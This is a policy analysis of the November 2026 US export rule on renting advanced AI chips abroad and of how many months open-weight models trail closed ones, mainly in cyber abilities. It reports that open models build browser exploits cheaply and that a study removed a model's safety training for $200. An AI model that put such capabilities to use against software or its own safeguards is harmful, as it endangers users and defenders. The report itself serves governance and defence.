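Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In October 2023 it also restricted exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS didn't specify whether this covered chips that a Chinese company used over the internet, such as those in a Malaysian data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology.

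Many companies that weren't allowed to buy AI chips concluded that they could rent them instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand shifted from China to nearby countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

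Before it wrote a rule, BIS issued guidance in May 2025 that called it a red flag if a data centre trained models for Chinese companies, because the work might serve military intelligence or weapons programmes (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). A year later, Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, another possible gap. BIS replied that such sales had needed a licence since 2023, but its guidance of 31 May 2026 let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

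BIS also set conditions on remote access for direct sales. Under a January 2026 rule, a company applying to sell certain chips to China must show that the buyer will screen out unauthorised remote users, and must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

In mid-January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority, Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would have given BIS explicit authority over remote access, but it was still only a proposal when BIS acted without it in November.

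### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. It took effect four days later. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP "to or for" companies from the restricted countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

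National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives most of the terms below. The date for shipments comes from Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), and the number of countries comes from Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

| Part of the rule | Terms |
|---|---|
| Restricted customers | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo; 22 countries in all, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
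| Data centres | Any foreign data centre, in allied countries too; linked sites count as one |
| Exemption | Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, if someone files a report with BIS |
| Data centres already serving such customers | Licence needed within 90 days |
| Shipments already on their way | May finish under the old rules by 21 December 2026 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence needed for advanced chips whatever the amount, unless the user is a US-headquartered company and the exporter reports monthly |
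| Public comments | Until 19 January 2027 |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that require a licence, except for deals among approved companies. The list of embargoed countries can change. BIS (2026) removed Cambodia in February, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still included it in a list of restricted countries in late November.

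According to VOA, BIS confirmed in guidance published on 1 December that some operators already serving restricted customers need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it will decide applications case by case. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, warns that an application still pending on that date isn't enough.

The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre's chips were bought to serve European customers and it later starts providing that much compute to Chinese ones, its owner needs a licence for the change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

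Chip exporters also have to ask about their customers' customers, with whom they have no contract. They must find out how the data centre checks its clients and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a prohibited use. The rules also cover a client in a permitted country if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

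The Trump administration's rule tightened control over the chips. It also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights, which had never been enforced.

### How many chips the threshold allows

The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That is 16,000 TPP per chip, so an eight-chip server has 128,000 TPP, about 1% of the threshold. A company from a restricted country could rent about 90 such servers, each running its own copy of a trillion-parameter model, and stay below the threshold.

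The rule therefore mainly limits training, and developers can still train some models without exceeding the threshold by using fewer chips for longer. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which are about as fast as H100s. Those chips add up to nearly three times the threshold, but 750 of them could have done the same work in about five months instead of two. A model that needed ten times as much compute would take more than four years to train on 750 chips, and would be obsolete by then.

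| Activity | H100-class chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 120-billion-parameter model | 1 | 0.1% |
| Running a trillion-parameter model | 8 | 1% |
| Training DeepSeek V3 in five months | 750 | 100% |
| Training DeepSeek V3 in two months, as DeepSeek did | 2,048 | 270% |

The table compares only computing speed, and assumes that 750 chips would work as efficiently as 2,048. It also leaves out failed runs and experiments. Newer chips have more TPP each. With chips twice as fast as the H100, a company would reach the threshold at 375 chips, and one server would provide about 2% of the threshold amount.

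AnJie Broad says the text doesn't settle whether the limit of 12 million TPP applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents one eight-chip server to each of 100 Chinese start-ups. Together they use 800 chips, or 12.8 million TPP. If BIS adds them up, the data centre needs a licence, although none of its customers could train a frontier model. If BIS counts each customer separately, each is at about 1% of the limit. Only adding them up would make it noticeably harder to rent chips for running a model.

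An older control may also cover some small rentals. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that its 2023 rule covers chips for a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the compute. That test has no minimum size, so it could apply to a small data centre with one main Chinese customer, but not if that customer rented the same servers from a large cloud company with thousands of clients.

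The November rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because it regulates chips that leave the country or change hands abroad. AnJie Broad also reads it as covering only foreign data centres. The 2024 proposal on American cloud companies would have dealt with domestic rentals.

### Why BIS can't simply lower the threshold

The threshold would have to fall from 12 million TPP to about 128,000 to catch someone renting enough chips to run a trillion-parameter model. At that level it would cover a single ordinary AI server. University labs, hospitals, film studios and small software companies all rent such servers, and most of them have no interest in hacking or weapons.

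As an invented example, suppose 50,000 customers rent at least one server of this size and 25 of them intend serious harm. A check that catches 80% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 20 dangerous customers and about 500 honest ones. Investigators would have to look into about 26 customers to find each dangerous one. Real checks would probably do worse, since the supplier can't see what the model is doing and a dangerous customer can give the same reasons as an honest one.

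Even at the present threshold, BIS had to make an exception for ordinary business. Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose what each user sees, and a large company may need more than 750 chips to do this. If the threshold were one-hundredth as high, BIS would need many more exceptions, and each would give dishonest customers another use they could falsely claim.

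The AI Diffusion Rule had been more generous to small buyers. It would have let a company in many countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That limit counted chips a company bought, while the new one counts computing power that restricted companies use remotely. Officials set both limits far above what it takes to run a model.

Keeping records would be much less of a burden than requiring licences, because honest customers would lose a few minutes instead of waiting weeks for a government decision. If every supplier verified and stored the names of customers who rented a whole server, the police could look them up after an attack. This wouldn't stop a first offence, and criminals could use false identities or stolen accounts, but it would still help investigators. Small suppliers and marketplaces compete partly on how quickly a customer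 can start. Unless they have to follow the same rule, people who want to avoid the check will go to them.

### Shell companies, smuggling and Megaspeed

Companies that can't buy or rent chips openly have used intermediaries. The public cases involve subsidiaries in third countries, buyers who hide the final customer, and smuggling.

The largest controversy concerns Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed associate, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. US policymakers are examining whether she is an asset of the Chinese government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down days before BIS released its rule, after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang and other matters. The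 Vanguard USA says the US government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. These are allegations, and the reports do not establish whether any chips reached China, or how many.

The sums are still large enough for one intermediary to matter. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, or 400 times the rule's threshold. If 1% of them had gone to a Chinese developer, that developer would have had 3,000, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

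Prosecutors have proved smaller cases. In December 2025, the US Justice Department made public an investigation of the network Gomes cites, which smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. At the same assumed price, $160 million would buy 4,000 chips, a small part of the suspected total. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

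Renting was attractive partly because it made smuggling unnecessary. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* argues that there was little reason to smuggle chips into China when renting abroad appeared to be legal. If the new rule ends large rentals, some customers may go back to smuggling. But an operation of that size would be far harder to hide than a single server, and they would need to bring in hundreds of chips, find a building with enough electricity and keep the machines running without the manufacturer's support.

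Foreign governments can help find large sites. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. An eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts, so reaching the threshold would take almost a megawatt. Electricity records could therefore reveal that a supposedly empty or half-finished site contains hundreds of chips, but they couldn't show which customer was using one server in a busy data centre.

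### Whether BIS can enforce its rule abroad

BIS has no inspectors in most of the world's data centres, so it depends on companies wanting to keep buying American chips. Under the rule, operators that continue serving restricted customers without a licence "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a cloud company that plans to replace its chips every few years, but less so to one that already has all the chips it wants and expects to close when they wear out.

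Banks may do some of BIS's work of checking customers. Dechert warns lenders that a licensing problem can delay a data centre, reduce its income and lower the value of the chips that secure the loan. A lender with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake therefore has good reason to ask who the customers are, and it can ask before construction begins.

The legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS now claims that much of this business has been illegal since 2023, and it advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the agency for presenting a new rule as one that had existed all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable. A company that relied on the agency's earlier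 advice would have a reasonable complaint, and a court might agree.

By early December the rule had been in force for about two weeks, too short to judge its results. Reuters' sources already expected it to delay new models from Moonshot and Z.AI, however. The number of licences BIS grants after February will matter as much as the threshold. If BIS approves most applications, the rule will mainly produce better records.

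### Whether controlling training is enough

Chips are generally a sensible place to start for a government that wants to influence who develops AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical objects which governments can count and withhold, and that very few companies can make the best ones. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy.

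The objection to these checks is that they work for developing a model but hardly at all for running one, because the hardware to run one costs less per hour than a restaurant meal for two. Barnett and colleagues considered it necessary to monitor chips for existing models, but since a copy runs on eight chips, that monitoring would have to cover a large part of the ordinary computer industry.

Supporters can reply that preventing a model from being trained prevents anyone from running it. Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a certain open-weight model. A check on rentals that stopped 90% of them would still leave 1,000, while stopping the training run would stop them all and require the authorities to watch only one developer.

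This reply holds for future models only if the control covers every developer who might publish one. The November rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, not on how dangerous a model is or whether its developer will release the weights. A French or American company can train a model on 100,000 chips and publish it without being subject to the rule. The rule also cannot affect GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which people have already downloaded.

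The rule also does little to prevent changes to existing models. Lermen and colleagues undid a model's safety training for $200. At $2 per chip-hour, that is enough to rent 750 chips for eight minutes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing would have a major impact on pretraining for flagship models, while measures against distillation would affect the later stages of training sooner. A developer who starts from a good open-weight model can skip pretraining, the stage that the rule makes difficult.

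Chinese developers may also stop needing American chips, and BIS can't control who rents Huawei chips in Chinese data centres. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. China still can't make enough chips for the training its companies want to do, and Triolo considers 2027 critical for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain a long training run. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions.

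## Estimating how long a restriction lasts

Even if nobody steals a model's weights or its customers' access keys, other developers will eventually build models that can do the same things, and some of them will publish the weights. A restriction therefore only delays wider access, and anyone relying on it needs to estimate for how long. The usual measure is the open-weight lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months.

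### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the spread of AI capabilities with a simple model. A developer spends an amount *i* on training, which buys *b* = f_h(*i*) calculations, where f_h depends on the price of chips. Those calculations produce performance *p* = f_a(*b*) = f_a(f_h(*i*)), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same money buys more performance every year.

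More efficient training has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer can reach a higher level on the same budget. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they can keep their lead while others catch up to the leaders' older models.

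Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of achieving the same result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. If a new capability costs $100 million to train at first and the cost falls at that rate, a company with $10 million could train it after 1.8 years, and a research group with $100,000 after 5.4 years. But by the time the company with $10 million can train it, the leader's $100 million buys as much as $1 billion did at the start, and the leader may have found something new. In practice, leaders have also raised their budgets, which widens the gap.

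The lead can disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending has improved them little since. Similarly, if a model could already find every flaw in a program, a better model would find no more.

The basic model also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. If the $10 million company publishes its weights, the research group gets the capability after 1.8 years instead of 5.4. The wait for everyone then depends on how soon the first developer willing to publish reaches the capability.

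### How analysts measure the lag

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To find how far an open model lags, an analyst can look up the first closed model that scored at least as high and count the time between the two release dates. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model in Epoch's table to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

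In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

UK AISI looked only at cyber abilities. It found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind on simulated network attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the gap had narrowed.

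Later measurements don't show a steady trend. Epoch AI's list of its studies, *Open-weight models*, includes an October estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a separate index for cyber abilities. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, estimated the same model's lag at around four months. In May, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Signal and Syntax. In July, it judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

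| Published | Measured by | Open model | Lag | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders | 3 months | General |
| May 2026 | CAISI, in Signal and Syntax | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Several fields |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders | 4 months | General |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Short cyber tasks |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Simulated network attacks |
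| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | General |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models | About 7 months | Reasoning about pictures |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Cyber |

The estimates differ partly because analysts used different tests and partly because some measured one model while others averaged several. A planner who needs a single range for cyber abilities could reasonably use four to seven months.

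When closed models improve quickly, an open model that lags by only a few months can be much less capable than the best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at the time.

### Why open models can look closer than they are

Some benchmarks can't separate the best models because those models all score near the maximum. Epoch AI found that this hid much of Claude Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 at building exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Newer, harder tests showed the difference.

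A model may also score well on a test because it has memorised the answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, though in some of them it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models. It makes the lag look too short only if open models rely on it more, and nobody has measured whether they do.

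Developers choose how to present their own results. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that Z.AI adjusted the time limit on one exploit test to each model's output speed. This is a fair way to compare ability, but it hides how long an attack would take. Developers can also train their models on problems that resemble well-known public tests, so a test they haven't seen is better evidence.

Other errors make the lag look too long. UK AISI probably underestimated the open models' capabilities slightly, and companies that host open models sometimes run compressed versions that do worse than the originals. These errors could partly offset the ones that make the lag look too short, but nobody knows by how much.

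### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Once a capability is available, its price keeps falling. Gundlach and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. If a task costs $1,000 now and the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will cost 1,000/*r*ᵗ dollars after *t* years.

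| Yearly fall | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $1,000 | $200 | $40 |
| 10 times | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |

Other estimates follow the price per token, which can fall at a different rate from the cost per task because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. In UK AISI's figures, 100 million tokens of a simulated attack cost about $85 at advertised prices with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 71-fold difference. On tasks that both models always solved, the cost per task fell from $12.50 to $0.28, a 45-fold difference. GLM-5.2's tokens cost about 50% less than those of Opus 4.6, but its cost per task was 60% less. Cost per task is the better measure for estimating what an attacker can afford.

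Both open models came out within five months of the closed models they matched, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's price fell much faster than MIT FutureTech's yearly rate. Part of the drop came from switching to a company that charges less, which a customer can do only once.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000. That would use the entire budget of a hobbyist in RAND's lowest class. If the price falls as in the table, $1,000 would buy 25 to 100 such attacks two years later. But Firefox's developers keep improving its security, which could make each attack harder to build and slow the fall in price.

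The trend also cannot be used to predict when a new capability will appear. The same researchers spent around $100,000 trying to build a similar attack on the Chrome browser and failed, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. They expect that better models may succeed, but until one does, there is no starting price from which to calculate a decline.

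The hardware needed for a given level of ability also shrinks over time. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If the same is true for hacking, people could run models with the hacking ability of April 2026's best models on their own computers by April 2027, and checks on rented chips would not detect them.

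### Predicting when open weights would match Mythos Preview

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in its tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was more worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one than by its ability to find flaws. Four to seven months after the model's announcement on 7 April 2026 is between 7 August and 7 November.

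Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, 140 days (about 4.6 months) after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). The difference is small enough to be chance, so the prediction was right on this test.

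Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but it also had a commercial reason not to find that a free model equalled its own restricted one. Memorisation could also explain the result, since the flaws in ExploitBench are public. Epoch's Firefox study used six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October, after GLM-5.3's weights were public, so the model couldn't have memorised fixes written after it was trained.

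Other tests give different dates. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports claims that GLM-5.2 was already in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws in chosen pieces of code, which would mean a lag of only ten weeks. On Epoch's cyber index, however, GLM-5.3 in August matched the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview. It also completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. An open model can therefore match one of Mythos Preview's abilities months before it matches the rest, so a useful prediction of when open models will catch up has to specify the ability.

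Mythos Preview was also an unusually large jump. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises Epoch's analysis, it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber abilities, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Adding seven months to the usual lag would have moved the prediction to between March and June 2027. That range was much too late for building exploits on ExploitBench, but could still prove right for the index as a whole. UK AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the jump.

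Z.AI also says that GLM-5.3's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. According to its page about the model, *GLM-5.3*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Its score on tests of building exploits more than doubled. GLM-5.3 was released only ten weeks after GLM-5.2, including a two-week delay for extra safety testing. A lag measured in June could therefore be out of date by September.

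### Whether controls are lengthening the lag

On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.AI was late with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release the model that month. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and thought the US rule on rented chips, which had taken effect a week earlier, could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

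The lag can grow by more than the delay to any single model, because an open model falls further behind every day until the next one appears. Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing weights and each new model were four months behind on the day it came out. With a release every six months, its best model would be between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release once a year, it would be between four and 16 months behind, or ten on average. Other publishers would reduce both averages, since users can switch to whichever open model is best.

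The evidence for the delays is thin. It comes from people Reuters didn't name, and only one of them linked Z.AI's delay to distillation. Large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons, and people close to a company may prefer to blame foreign restrictions. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to VOA, Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its design, not distillation. If that is true, defences against distillation should not slow Moonshot much. But OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and that it linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

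Z.AI also released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, building it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, Z.AI may have found a way to improve its models without the huge training run needed for GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI had already shown how much cyber ability a developer can add without training a new base model.

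Moving to Huawei's chips would also avoid the rule, but the supply is still too small. Renting in Europe instead of Southeast Asia would not avoid it, because it also covers data centres in allied countries. A developer could spread its work over several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold in each, but training one model that way is slow and difficult. Some Chinese customers seem to have already left Asian data centres. The Business Times reported in late November that the centres were looking for American clients to replace them. It also reported that the hourly rent for one of Nvidia's newest chips had fallen by 7% since the end of October, although a drop that small could have other causes.

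The lag also depends on how fast the leaders move. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American labs were slowing their releases because of security risks while Chinese labs pressed ahead. If both sides slow down equally, the lag stays the same, but defenders get more time before the next dangerous capability appears. The controls have probably delayed some models, but it will take at least one more round of releases to see whether they have lengthened the lag.

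### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to search its Firefox browser for flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 of them. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

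Many of these flaws would have been hard to find by other means. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some let code escape the sandbox, the closed compartment in which Firefox runs a website's code. The usual automated tests, which feed a program large amounts of random input, rarely find such flaws.

Mozilla needed access to the restricted model as well as the time. It fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. At the 2025 rate, 423 fixes would have taken 14 to 21 months, but an open model could have been finding the same flaws after about five. Keeping Mythos Preview from everyone, including Mozilla, would have delayed attackers but left most of the flaws unfixed. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues recommended using a lead this way, suggesting that the leaders' models could find flaws before weaker models could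 exploit them.

Mozilla believes that defenders can now win. It reasons that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for one the developers had missed. If a model finds nearly all of them cheaply, this advantage shrinks. But Mozilla has a large security team, and few software projects could deal with 423 fixes in a month.

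### When a delay goes to waste

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Suppose it takes 20 days to find a flaw, 60 days to repair it and 90 days for a hospital to install the update. The hospital is protected from that flaw after 170 days. If open models lag by 140 days, attackers with an open model have 30 days to use the flaw. If the hospital never installs the update, a longer lag only postpones the danger.

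When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, according to daily.dev's summary. Anthropic had only recently reported them, so this is not surprising, but it means developers had almost all of the work left to do when the delay began.

Fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix before most users have it, and a model can work out the original flaw from it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox fixes. In Epoch's later study, GLM-5.3 did similar work in 12 to 48 hours per version, and its attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. Each attack also used the same previously unreported flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October after Epoch reported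 it.

So Mozilla's months of repairs had removed hundreds of other flaws but had not made Firefox safe from an open model. The company is now trying to shorten the time when attackers can see a fix that users haven't installed. In *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Thomas describes Mozilla's plan to stagger fixes for different layers of the browser's defences, so that attackers can't easily learn about two flaws at once and combine them. Mozilla also keeps some of its tests secret until users have the update, because a test can reveal how to trigger a flaw.

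Defenders who can't use the restricted model gain much less from the delay. They benefit from fixes to the software they buy, but they can't search their own systems with a model of that quality until one is more widely available, perhaps only when attackers get an open one too. Giving these defenders access sooner would help them, but it would also create more accounts that could leak.

It may be impossible to prepare a defence against some dangers in time. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If the defence is a vaccine, most of the work would still be unfinished after a lag of seven months. They advise governments to watch for early signs of such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict their spread.
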